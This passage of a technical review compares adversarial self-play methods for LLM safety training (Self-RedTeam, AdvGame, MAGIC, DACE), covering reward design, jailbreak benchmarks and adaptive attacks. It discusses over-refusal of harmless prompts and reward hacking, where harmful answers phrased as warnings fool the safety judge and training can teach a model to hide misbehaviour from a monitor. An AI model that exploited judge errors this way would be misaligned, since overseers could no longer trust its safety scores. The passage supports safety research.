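2. Suppose the defender's answer to some prompt scored below 0. An attacker that sent only this prompt would push the average below 0, and therefore below V. The attacker would gain by doing so, which is impossible at equilibrium. No such prompt exists.

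The conclusion covers all prompts, including those the attacker never sends. It depends on an exact equilibrium, a judge that is always right, and a score of 0 for every refusal, even of a harmless prompt. If refusing a harmless prompt scored below 0, a defender could no longer guarantee itself a score of 0 by refusing everything, and the first step of the argument would fail.

The rewards in the table above give a refusal a + b or a − b instead of 0. The argument still works if a is larger than b, because every refusal then earns a positive reward and every harmful answer a negative one. The rewards for format and for keeping the seed's intent are a bigger problem because they are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as limits on which strategies are allowed, with the actual rewards as soft penalties that only approximate these limits. They write that the theorem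 then applies unchanged. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything defender that the first step depends on. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the others safely, if such a defender exists.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, as the authors acknowledge in the appendix. During training, the defender's share of safe answers settled near 100 per cent, which the authors take as a sign that training came close to equilibrium. But after training, the five models gave harmful answers to between 21 and 54 per cent of WildJailbreak's attacks. By the reasoning of the second step, an attacker that sent only those attacks would have done much better than the one in training, so the game had not reached equilibrium.

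*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out another gap, which is that the theorem limits only the average score on each prompt, while a language model picks its answers partly at random. Suppose the defender gives an excellent answer to a certain prompt 60 per cent of the time, scoring 1, and a harmful answer 40 per cent of the time, scoring −1. The average is 0.2, so if V is 0.1, the attacker has no reason to send this prompt, and the defender can go on giving harmful answers to it at equilibrium.

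Their own theorem solves this problem with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. A refusal never scores below zero, so the best possible score on any prompt cannot be negative. A defender that always responds optimally gives only answers with that best score, so every answer is safe.

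This stronger conclusion depends on a stronger assumption, that the defender is optimal on every prompt. Such a defender is safe no matter who writes the prompts, so the proof never uses the attacker's strategy. A real defender can train on only a small sample of possible prompts. The attacker is useful because it chooses that sample, but the theorem does not cover how well it chooses.

### Whether the attacker should gain what the defender loses

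Paulus and colleagues at Meta published AdvGame in December 2025 and presented it at the same ICML as Self-RedTeam. The attacker again rewrites seeds from WildJailbreak, but it is a separate model from the defender. The defender also has a slightly different task. It should answer harmless prompts helpfully and respond to harmful ones with safe information on a related subject, which is called a deflection.

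AdvGame judges the attacker by the defender's criterion, but with harmful and harmless seeds swapped, to keep it from winning with gibberish. The attacker does well if the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. The table shows the difference for a harmful seed.

| Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | Wins | Loses | Loses |
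| Harmful compliance | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |

Training uses comparisons between pairs instead of scores:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed.
2. A judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning. A version that doesn't will lose to one that does.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version, and the judge picks the better one by the defender's criterion.
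4. The judge compares the winning answers to the two versions by the attacker's criterion. This decides which version was the better attack.
5. Both models update their weights to favour the winners.

Because step 4 uses only winning answers, the attacker practises against a slightly better defender than the current one. For step 5, Paulus and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

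−log σ( β · log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β · log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) )

- y₊ is the winning answer and y₋ is the losing one.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- π is the model under training, π₀ is the reference model, and β is 0.1.

The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely, compared with the loser, than the reference model does. For the attacker, the seed replaces x and the two versions replace the answers.

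This game also has an equilibrium, but a less absolute one than in the two theorems. If R(x, y) is the reward implied by the judge's preferences, the ideal defender is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. If a safe and a harmful answer start out equally likely and the safe one has a reward that is higher by 1, the harmful one ends up about 22,000 times less likely. As in MAGIC's theorem, the ideal answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. The derivation also lets the ideal defender know whether the seed was harmful, which the real defender has to infer from the rewritten prompt.

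The gibberish objection applies to a judge that checks for good deflections and helpful answers. It applies less well to Self-RedTeam, whose judge, WildGuard, only classifies whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If WildGuard labels gibberish as neither, an attacker that provokes it with a harmful prompt receives b − a, which is negative when a is larger than b. The defender could still exploit the judge, because gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt would earn it the full a + b. The KL penalty makes this unlikely, since the starting model almost never writes gibberish.

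### One set of weights or two

The main reasons for sharing weights are practical. Liu and colleagues need memory for only one model, and the same updates improve both roles. They also report that the same training settings worked for Llama and Qwen models.

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender because updates meant for one role can affect the other, so the attacker might start refusing to write attacks. They add that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues argue that training the same weights on opposing objectives inevitably causes gradient conflicts, where an update that helps one role undoes progress in the other.

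A single model can in principle learn both to write attacks and to refuse harmful requests, because the two roles have different instructions. Interference between the roles is therefore not inevitable, and its extent depends on how far the model uses the same internal features for both. Llama gives some reason for concern. Its safety-trained version refuses to write attacks, so a shared model has to unlearn refusal as the attacker while strengthening it as the defender. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues therefore start the attacker from an "abliterated" copy, which has had its tendency to refuse removed.

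Even if the roles do not interfere in training, a user who can give the finished Self-RedTeam model the attacker's instructions may get a trained attacker. A developer who uses separate weights for the two roles can keep the attacker private.

The closest thing to a direct test is a variant of AdvGame that learns from scores, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps separate weights and the swapped reward. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached an ASR of 22.3 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1 for Self-RedTeam under the same test judge. On HarmBench, another set of attacks, the gap was much smaller, at 14.9 against 16.8. The variant differs from Self-RedTeam in its weights, reward and training judge. AdvGame runs could also take up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four. The comparison therefore does not show that separate weights caused the difference in ASR.

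MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners, combines separate weights for the attacker and defender with a zero-sum safety reward. They also found that an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker with supervised learning. They used 440 unsafe requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, including slang, role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning that could lead from each request to its rewritten form, and the attacker learned to imitate both the reasoning and the result. It learned from another 20,000 examples to make harmless prompts look suspicious.

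The two models then take turns training, starting with the defender. Each trains for 15 steps while the other is frozen. Each update uses GRPO with four outputs per prompt. The rewards follow the same pattern as Self-RedTeam's, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Only the attacker has to write out hidden reasoning.

MAGIC leaves out the reward for keeping the seed's intent, and it decides whether a refusal was correct based on the seed, not the rewritten prompt. If the attacker rewrites a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, the defender still gets 1.5 for refusing and only 0.5 for a safe, helpful answer, so it learns to refuse harmless prompts. The attacker is instructed to keep the prompt harmful, but the reward doesn't enforce this. This problem follows from the published formulas, which don't show how often it happens in training.

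Supervised training of the initial attacker made the defender more helpful but, unexpectedly, no more resistant to attacks. When Wen and colleagues used an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as the initial attacker instead, the resulting defender had an ASR of 8.0 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8 per cent for the full system. But it answered only 87.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, while the full system answered 96.8 per cent.

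### Results against the starting models

All three papers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives its scores before and after training. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell a model to act as a character without restrictions. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests with alarming wording. Compliance is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answers, or 100 minus the ORR. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

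| Qwen2.5-7B, per cent | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge in testing | WildGuard | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
| ASR on WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 |
| ASR on DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 |
| Compliance on WildJailbreak | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| Compliance on XSTest | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
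| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| MMLU | 71.7 → 71.9 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 73.3 → 73.5 |

In each column, ASR falls sharply and compliance falls slightly, but readers can't rank the methods by comparing columns. The same untrained model has an ASR of 86.4 per cent on WildJailbreak in one paper and about 70 per cent in the other two, which use different judges.

Two judges can also agree about a model before it is trained and disagree afterwards. Before MAGIC's training, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o both gave Qwen2.5-7B an ASR of about 25 per cent on HarmBench's plainly worded harmful requests. After it, Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training rewards, put the ASR at 1.9 per cent, while GPT-4o put it at 13.4 per cent. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring. Self-RedTeam also uses the same judge for training and much of its testing,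 whereas AdvGame uses open models as judges in training and GPT-4o in testing.

Two other groups tested Self-RedTeam's released Qwen2.5-7B model and reproduced only some of its results. Both confirmed a large improvement on WildJailbreak but found almost none on DAN, where Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.3 per cent before and after training, and Wen and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent before and 32.3 after. The headline improvement of "up to 95%" matches the relative drop in ASR for Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. The same model's relative drop was smaller on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where ASR fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent.

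#### Over-refusal

AdvGame's Llama model shows the largest trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Its ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, but its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also fell, from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance across their experiments as slight, yet this model refuses about three in ten of these harmless prompts. On XSTest, its compliance rose from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate the form of a jailbreak, while XSTest's are short and direct, so the model may have learned to refuse prompts that are built like attacks. It remained vulnerable to DAN attacks, where its rate of harmful answers fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent.

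In the original paper, Self-RedTeam's Llama model complied with 93.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but the figure was only 72.8 per cent when Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the public code. In Self-RedTeam's hardest test, Liu and colleagues started from an abliterated Llama, a version modified to suppress refusals. Training cut the attack success rate from 99.1 to 24.0 per cent, but compliance with harmless prompts also fell, from 99.2 to 80.6 per cent. MAGIC reduced Llama's compliance less, from 99.2 to 96.8 per cent. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's compliance by about five percentage points on both sets of harmless prompts.

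#### General ability

MMLU scores barely change in any of the papers, but MMLU tests general knowledge, which this training would not be expected to damage. Conversation and instruction-following suffer more. With the game rewards alone, Self-RedTeam lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score from 33.4 to 20.7. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 answers that the starting model wrote. This brought the score back up to 34.9, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 31.8 to 48.9 per cent.

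The Self-RedTeam paper attributes the loss to training for the game reward alone, but its figures suggest that the reasoning format causes most of it. A version trained on the same game without hidden reasoning or the extra fine-tuning scored 31.7. The other three safety-trained models show the same pattern. The format also affects scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as length limits. The full version of Self-RedTeam lost between 5.9 and 8.5 points on IFEval, depending on the model, while MAGIC, whose defender does not use the format, lost only 0.4 on Qwen2.5-7B.

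Whether hidden reasoning helps a defender seems to depend on the model and the rest of its training. Without the extra fine-tuning, Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 85.2 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with hidden reasoning and 52.8 per cent without it. Wen and colleagues saw the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B, where making the defender reason first reduced compliance on XSTest from 94.5 to 70.0 per cent.

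AdvGame preserved general ability best on the tests its authors chose. On Arena-Hard, another comparison of chat answers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama from 33.6 to 41.0. Paulus and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to generating the training text with models that use a moving average of recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without the averaging, the trained Qwen model's ASR on WildJailbreak was 49.5 per cent instead of 8.5, a bigger difference than they got from freezing the attacker.

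#### Attacks that adapt to the defender

The benchmarks above use attacks written in advance. Adaptive attacks respond to the model under test and are usually harder to resist. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

| Type of attack | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model revises the prompt after each failure (PAIR) | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
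| Another model searches a tree of revisions (TAP) | Not reported | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| An algorithm uses the defender's gradients to find a string of characters (GCG) | Not reported | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |
| An algorithm recombines successful prompts (AutoDAN) | 55.5 → 33.6 | Not reported | 47.8 → 24.4 |
| Several models plan and conduct a conversation over several turns (X-Teaming) | 88.0 → 80.0 | Not reported | 94.9 → 85.4 |

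The papers again use different judges, and they also allow different numbers of attempts per attack. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in readable language, so it is less surprising that the gradient-based attack still succeeds a quarter of the time. When they ran that attack on Self-RedTeam's Qwen model, it succeeded slightly less often, 23.4 per cent of the time.

Conversations over several turns remain the most successful attack in the table. Both papers that tested them count an attack on a harmful request as successful if any of ten planned conversations works. MAGIC lowered the success rate of individual conversations from 50.7 to 43.0 per cent. An even stronger attack, a version of AutoDAN that builds a library of strategies, still succeeded against MAGIC's defender 54.7 per cent of the time, down from 75.0.

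These figures look very different from the defender's record against its own training partner. Wen and colleagues had their trained attacker rewrite 600 harmful requests once each. It succeeded against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for an untrained attacker. It also did better than the untrained attacker against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. But it succeeded against MAGIC's own defender only 9.0 per cent of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5 per cent.

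## How joint training goes off course: narrow attacks and forgotten defences

Training two models at once is harder than training one, because each model changes the problem the other has to solve. In single-model RL, the prompts and the judge stay the same, so an answer that gets a high reward early in training will still get one later. In joint training, an attack that worked earlier may fail once the defender has learned from it, and a good defence may become less useful once the attacker has switched to different attacks.

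In an invented example, an attacker can use two disguises, A and B, which succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time. It uses A, the defender trains on A, and A's success rate falls to 5 per cent. The attacker then switches to B. The defender now trains only on B and is no longer rewarded for resisting A, so A's success rate may drift back up to 40 per cent while B's falls to 5. The attacker returns to A and the cycle starts again. Both models keep improving against their current opponent, but the defender never resists both disguises at once.

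*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies two failures of this kind. In attack strategy collapse, the attacker settles on a few kinds of attack. In adversarial forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to attacks it met earlier. The paper argues that each failure makes the other worse, because a defender that has seen only a few kinds of attack gives the attacker little reason to try others. Some of its authors also worked on MAGIC, the system with separate attacker and defender models that take turns training.

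### Measuring the two failures

To measure collapse, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells. Each cell combines one of 12 risk categories, such as privacy or elections, with one of 10 styles, such as slang or role play. If p_b is the share of attacks in cell b, the entropy of the attacks is

H(p) = −Σ p_b · log p_b, summed over all cells

The entropy H(p) is 0 if every attack falls in the same cell and log 120 = 4.79 if the attacks are spread evenly across all 120 cells. The attacker has collapsed if H(p) / log 120 is below a threshold between 0 and 1, which the definition does not specify. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among 12 cells has an entropy of 2.48 and a ratio of 0.52. For any entropy H, e to the power H is the number of equally used cells that would produce it.

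The formula for forgetting is

F(t₀, t) = average over x in S(t₀) of [ ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x) ]

- S(t₀) is the set of attacks that drew unsafe answers at training step t₀.
- ASR_t(x) is the probability that attack x draws an unsafe answer from the defender at the later step t.

The defender counts as having forgotten if F exceeds a small tolerance. This sets a high bar for forgetting, because F compares the attacks' current success rate with their rate when they first worked, before the defender had learned from them. Disguise A succeeded 60 per cent of the time at first, 5 per cent after training and 40 per cent later. Its F is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which doesn't count as forgetting, although the defender lost almost two thirds of its improvement from training.

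### Evidence that attackers narrow

An attacker's tactics narrow most when its target never changes, because a frozen defender never closes a gap and the attacker can keep exploiting the same one. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, with an attacker trained against a frozen defender. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker facing the frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent under self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives rare ones little weight, was 1.9 against the frozen defender and 4.6 under self-play. The attacker facing the frozen defender also kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else.

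However, a learning defender does not guarantee varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, the attacks were less varied than in any other version they compared.

Yu and colleagues found a different problem in MAGIC's attacker. They had several attackers rewrite 600 plainly worded harmful requests and sent the rewritten versions to four models outside the training pair, with GPT-4o as judge. They also tested the attackers on MAGIC's and DACE's trained defenders.

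| Attacker | Average ASR on four outside models (%) | ASR on MAGIC's defender (%) | ASR on DACE's defender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.46 | 10.50 | 10.33 |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88 | 7.67 | 4.00 |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46 | 15.00 | 4.50 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71 | 16.33 | 5.33 |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was weaker than the untrained one against each of the four outside models. Wen and colleagues saw that their attacker had more trouble improving late in training and concluded that the game was settling into an equilibrium. That seems unlikely, because the untrained attacker would have succeeded almost three times as often against MAGIC's defender as the trained one did.

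DACE's attacker also does worse against its own defender than the untrained attacker does. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong defence, because the same attacker often succeeds elsewhere. The result also suggests that both defenders specialise in resisting the attackers they trained with.

MAGIC's attacker could have declined without its attacks becoming narrow. MAGIC doesn't reward its attacker for keeping a harmful seed harmful, and the attacker scores higher when the defender answers safely than when it refuses. An attacker that can no longer break the defender can therefore raise its score by turning harmful requests into harmless ones, which would fail against every other model too. The transfer test can't distinguish this from narrowness. DACE's refusal reward has the same form, so its attacker has a similar incentive.

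A direct count gives mixed evidence. In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 55 of the 120 cells and DACE's covered 106. But DACE's attacker used many of its cells rarely, so the entropies were close, at 3.38 for MAGIC and 3.46 for DACE. These are equivalent to about 29 and 32 equally used cells, which makes the two attackers almost equally narrow by the entropy definition. Self-BLEU, which rises when attacks repeat the same phrases, was modestly higher for MAGIC (0.500) than for DACE (0.434).

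### Rewarding neglected kinds of attack

DACE keeps MAGIC's alternating blocks of 15 steps and adds a remedy for each failure. Both remedies use an archive of successful attacks. Against collapse, the attacker earns an extra reward when its attack would make the archive more varied:

R_div(x) = max( 0 , [H(archive with x) − H(archive)] / [largest such gain from any cell] )

The program multiplies this by 1 if the attack succeeds and by 0.5 if it fails. The next table shows the calculation for an invented grid of four cells with ten archived attacks.

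| Cell | Attacks in the archive | Change in entropy from one more | Extra reward if it succeeds | Extra reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.019 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.097 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.223 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The division keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. With 100 attacks in the same proportions, adding one attack in the empty cell raises the entropy by only 0.047 but still earns the full reward of 1.

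This reward also helps the attacker keep learning even when its attacks fail. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DACE's attackers succeeded against defenders from the same round at most about 3 per cent of the time. At a 3 per cent success rate, all four rewrites of a harmful request fail in about 89 per cent of groups. If the defender refuses all four, they all earn the same safety reward, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The extra reward can still favour the rewrite from the least used cell.

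Because failed attacks never enter the archive, an attacker could keep earning 0.5 for attempts in a cell where nothing works, but DACE's archive had successful attacks in all 120 cells by step 200. The program also relies on the cell the attacker declares, so the attacker could cheat by naming a rare cell and writing a familiar attack. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier check 4,000 rewrites at each of three stages. Its label matched the declared cell 94 to 96 per cent of the time, and the mismatched rewrites earned no more extra reward on average than the others.

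The reward probably increases the variety of styles more than the variety of subjects. The attacker's instructions require it to stay on the topic of the seed, which largely fixes the risk category. GRPO compares rewrites of the same seed, which differ mainly in style.

### Replaying old attacks

Against forgetting, DACE's defender practises on 64 new attacks and 32 archived ones at each step. The archive keeps two numbers for each attack: s counts the tests in which it worked, and f counts those in which it failed. A new entry starts with s = 1 and f = 0. Its estimated danger is

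p̂ = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. The distribution shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is, and it narrows as evidence grows. In each test the defender writes four answers, and the attack succeeds if any of them is unsafe. An attack that draws an unsafe answer 20 per cent of the time will succeed in 59 per cent of tests, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

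The program chooses the 32 attacks by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number from each attack's Beta distribution and replays the attacks with the highest draws. Suppose one attack is new, while another has worked in eight tests and failed in four. Their estimated success rates are almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.64. But the new attack's draw exceeds 0.9 about 19 per cent of the time, while the older attack's does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The program is therefore more likely to replay the attack with fewer tests. An attack that has worked in many tests and never failed also gets high draws, so the defender keeps practising on proven threats.

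Because the defender changes, the program gives old evidence less weight by multiplying s and f, the counts of successes and failures, by 0.9 at the start of each round. If the attack that had eight successes and four failures goes untested for ten rounds, its counts shrink to 2.8 and 1.4. The estimate falls only to 0.61, but the curve becomes wider, so the program is more likely to test the attack again.

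An attack leaves the archive when p̂ is below 0.45 and s + f is above 2. It takes two safe results to remove a new attack, because they lower its p̂ to 0.4. Removal also lowers the count for the attack's cell, so the attacker gets a larger reward for finding new attacks there.

SSP, another self-play system from 2026, also replays old attacks. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranks them by the judge's score, which takes only a few values, plus a bonus that depends on how often the defender has revisited them. They object that this score doesn't distinguish an attack tested once from one tested ten times, that a single lucky refusal can push a dangerous attack down the list, and that old results never lose weight. But their component tests remove the replay pool instead of replacing its ranking with SSP's, so they don't show how much the Beta estimates add to replay itself.

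The program is also limited in how often it can update these estimates, because the archive holds up to 4,000 attacks and a round includes only 15 × 32 = 480 replays. Average estimates above 0.6 in the final archive are weak evidence that the program keeps retesting attacks that are still dangerous, although Yu and colleagues interpret them that way. An attack that the program never retests starts at 0.67 and still has an estimate of 0.605 after six rounds of decay, and training lasts only ten rounds.

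### What the two remedies achieve

Yu and colleagues removed each remedy in turn and tested the final defender on 4,000 attacks saved around an earlier step of the same training run.

| Version of DACE | Cells covered at step 300 (%) | Entropy at step 300 | ASR of attacks from step 100 (%) | ASR of attacks from step 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 4.32 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Without the coverage reward | 34.7 | 2.49 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
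| Without replay | 99.1 | 4.25 | 24.5 | 12.8 |

Without the coverage reward, the archive is about as varied as one with 12 equally used cells, compared with 75 for the full system. Without replay, attacks from step 100 succeed almost twice as often as recent ones, which is what forgetting would produce. But the table doesn't give F, because it leaves out how often the old attacks succeeded when they were new. The full system's defender could also practise on archived attacks, so its figures may be low partly because it remembered particular prompts.

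The remedies work better together than separately. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker chooses a cell from the grid in all four versions.

| | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coverage reward | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| With the coverage reward | 16.0 | 6.8 |

The coverage reward lowers the attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points without replay and by 8.2 with it. MAGIC scores 19.8 without even the grid of categories and styles, so the grid does little unless the attacker gets a reward for using all of it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

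DACE achieves its low ASR without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. The trained Qwen2.5-7B complies with 99.4 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and 94.0 per cent of XSTest's, about the same as before training. The extra replays increase the number of generated answers by about 25 per cent per round.

Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards in training and also judged these results. When Yu and colleagues used WildGuard or GPT-4o to judge the same defender, its ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 6.8 to 25.7 per cent. They accept that the near-zero scores in their main results depend on the training judge. DACE's advantage over MAGIC is more robust, since it had the lower ASR in 22 of 24 comparisons under the other two judges.

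MAGIC and DACE also remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time against MAGIC and 42.8 per cent against DACE. The difference was smaller for the tree-search attack TAP, which succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time against MAGIC and 33.4 per cent against DACE.

In conversations over several turns, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94.9 per cent for the untrained model, 85.4 per cent for MAGIC and 79.1 per cent for DACE. The attack still worked against DACE for about 125 of the 158 harmful requests. Each cell of DACE's grid describes a single prompt, so neither the coverage reward nor the replay pool covers attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

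#### Comparisons that cross judges

Yu and colleagues took their figures for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam from the MAGIC paper. They also reran MAGIC, but not Self-RedTeam. None of MAGIC's scores on the main safety benchmarks changed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

For the Llama model, Wen and colleagues had in turn copied Self-RedTeam's scores from its original paper. All eleven safety and compliance scores in DACE's table match those Liu and colleagues published. But Liu and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge, while the later papers name Qwen3Guard as their standard. Even the untrained Llama model's scores differ. Its ASR on HarmBench's plain requests is 16.3 per cent in the Self-RedTeam paper and 9.4 per cent in the two later papers.

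On WildJailbreak, DACE's table therefore compares an ASR of 21.4 per cent for Self-RedTeam from one evaluation with 11.8 per cent for DACE from another. The gap reflects both the method and the evaluation, and their effects can't be separated. Paulus and colleagues measured 11.5 per cent when they trained their own Llama copy of Self-RedTeam and used GPT-4o as judge. DACE may still be the better method for Llama, but this table can't show that. The comparison for the Qwen models is sounder, because Wen and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's released models with their own judge.

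### Averaging the weights

AdvGame, which trains a separate attacker and defender on pairwise comparisons, makes the moving target move more smoothly. The models that write the training text are moving averages of the models under training:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

A sudden change in either the attacker or the defender therefore reaches the other gradually. Paulus and colleagues describe γ = 0.95 as a decay rate. Usually that would mean the old average makes up 95 per cent of each new average, so a change takes effect over roughly 20 steps. Read literally, their formula gives the 95 per cent to the current model weights instead, which would smooth very little.

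They tested this choice on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version of AdvGame | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6 | 5.1 | 15.0 |
| No averaging | 49.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 |

On all three benchmarks, averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned to attack.

Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest output may overfit to recent changes. Their loss function, DPO, lets them avoid this because it can learn from text that a slightly different version of the model wrote. But the test removes averaging from both models. Each model then faces a less steady partner and also learns from less steady text of its own, so the test doesn't show which causes the damage. WaltzRL keeps the partner steadier in another way, by freezing the conversation agent while the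 feedback agent learns the basics.

Smoother training is unlikely to prevent forgetting over longer periods. An average over about 20 steps retains almost nothing of the defender from 200 steps earlier, but a replay pool can bring back the attacks from that time.

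## The judge that rewards both agents

Replay and weight averaging help a defender retain its training, but the judge determines which answers that training rewards. All the systems described so far rely on a model's judgment of safety instead of measuring harm directly. WaltzRL and Self-RedTeam reward answers that the classifier WildGuard labels safe. MAGIC and DACE use another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and AdvGame uses a general language model with written instructions. A model can therefore raise its reward either by answering more safely or by giving harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones. Exploiting the judge's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

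### How training concentrates the judge's errors

Suppose a judge mislabels only 2 per cent of a model's answers to a harmful request, because it fails to detect harmful instructions worded as a warning. It gives a score of 0 to answers it labels harmful, 0.6 to refusals, and 1 to answers it labels both safe and useful. The last column of the table shows the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. As with AdvGame's ideal defender, each share is the starting share times exp(score / β), rescaled so that the column adds up to 100.

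| Kind of answer | Judge's score | Share before training (%) | Share after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0 | 53 | 0.03 |
| Harmful, worded as a warning | 1 | 2 | 25.9 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 40 | 9.5 |
| Safe and useful | 1 | 5 | 64.6 |

The attack success rate (ASR) measured by the judge falls from 53 per cent to almost zero, while the true rate falls from 55 to 26 per cent. Training has made the model safer, but it has also raised the judge's error rate from 2 to 26 per cent, because almost all the remaining harmful answers are of a kind the judge misses. A developer who had checked the judge only on the untrained model's answers would not have expected this increase.

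This happens only if the judge's errors follow a pattern. If the judge mislabelled 2 per cent of answers at random, the model would have nothing to exploit, because no wording would be more likely than any other to fool the judge.

In WaltzRL, a single error by the judge can reward both agents. Suppose the feedback agent correctly flags an openly harmful draft but suggests wording it as a warning. If the judge labels the still-harmful revision safe, the conversation agent earns 1 and the feedback agent earns 0.75, the same as for a real repair. Making DIR depend on correct flags doesn't help, because the same judge determines which flags count as correct. In stage 1, the feedback agent also earns less for flagging a harmful draft that the judge missed (0.1) than for leaving it alone (0.35). It therefore learns not to flag the kinds of harmful drafts the judge misses, and it keeps this habit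 in deployment. These figures follow from the published reward formula and don't show how often such cases occur.

Adding an attacker doesn't necessarily expose the judge's errors. In a zero-sum game, the attacker loses whenever the judge labels an answer safe, so it has little reason to keep sending a prompt that elicits harm the judge can't see. It gains when the judge labels a harmless answer harmful, and the defender then learns to avoid that answer. Similarly, rewarding a model for passing a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour.

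Models can exploit other parts of the reward too. TriPlay-RL, which also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, penalises attacks that repeat phrases or closely resemble each other in meaning. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can avoid the penalty by rewording the same strategy.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

AdvGame's judge compares two answers to the same prompt and only has to pick the better one. Paulus and colleagues prefer this to scoring each answer separately because harm has no objective scale, and a language model may apply its own scale differently from one prompt to the next.

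They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by having the judge score each answer separately and treating the higher-scoring one as the winner. The rest of the method stayed the same. GPT-4o judged the safety tests in both cases.

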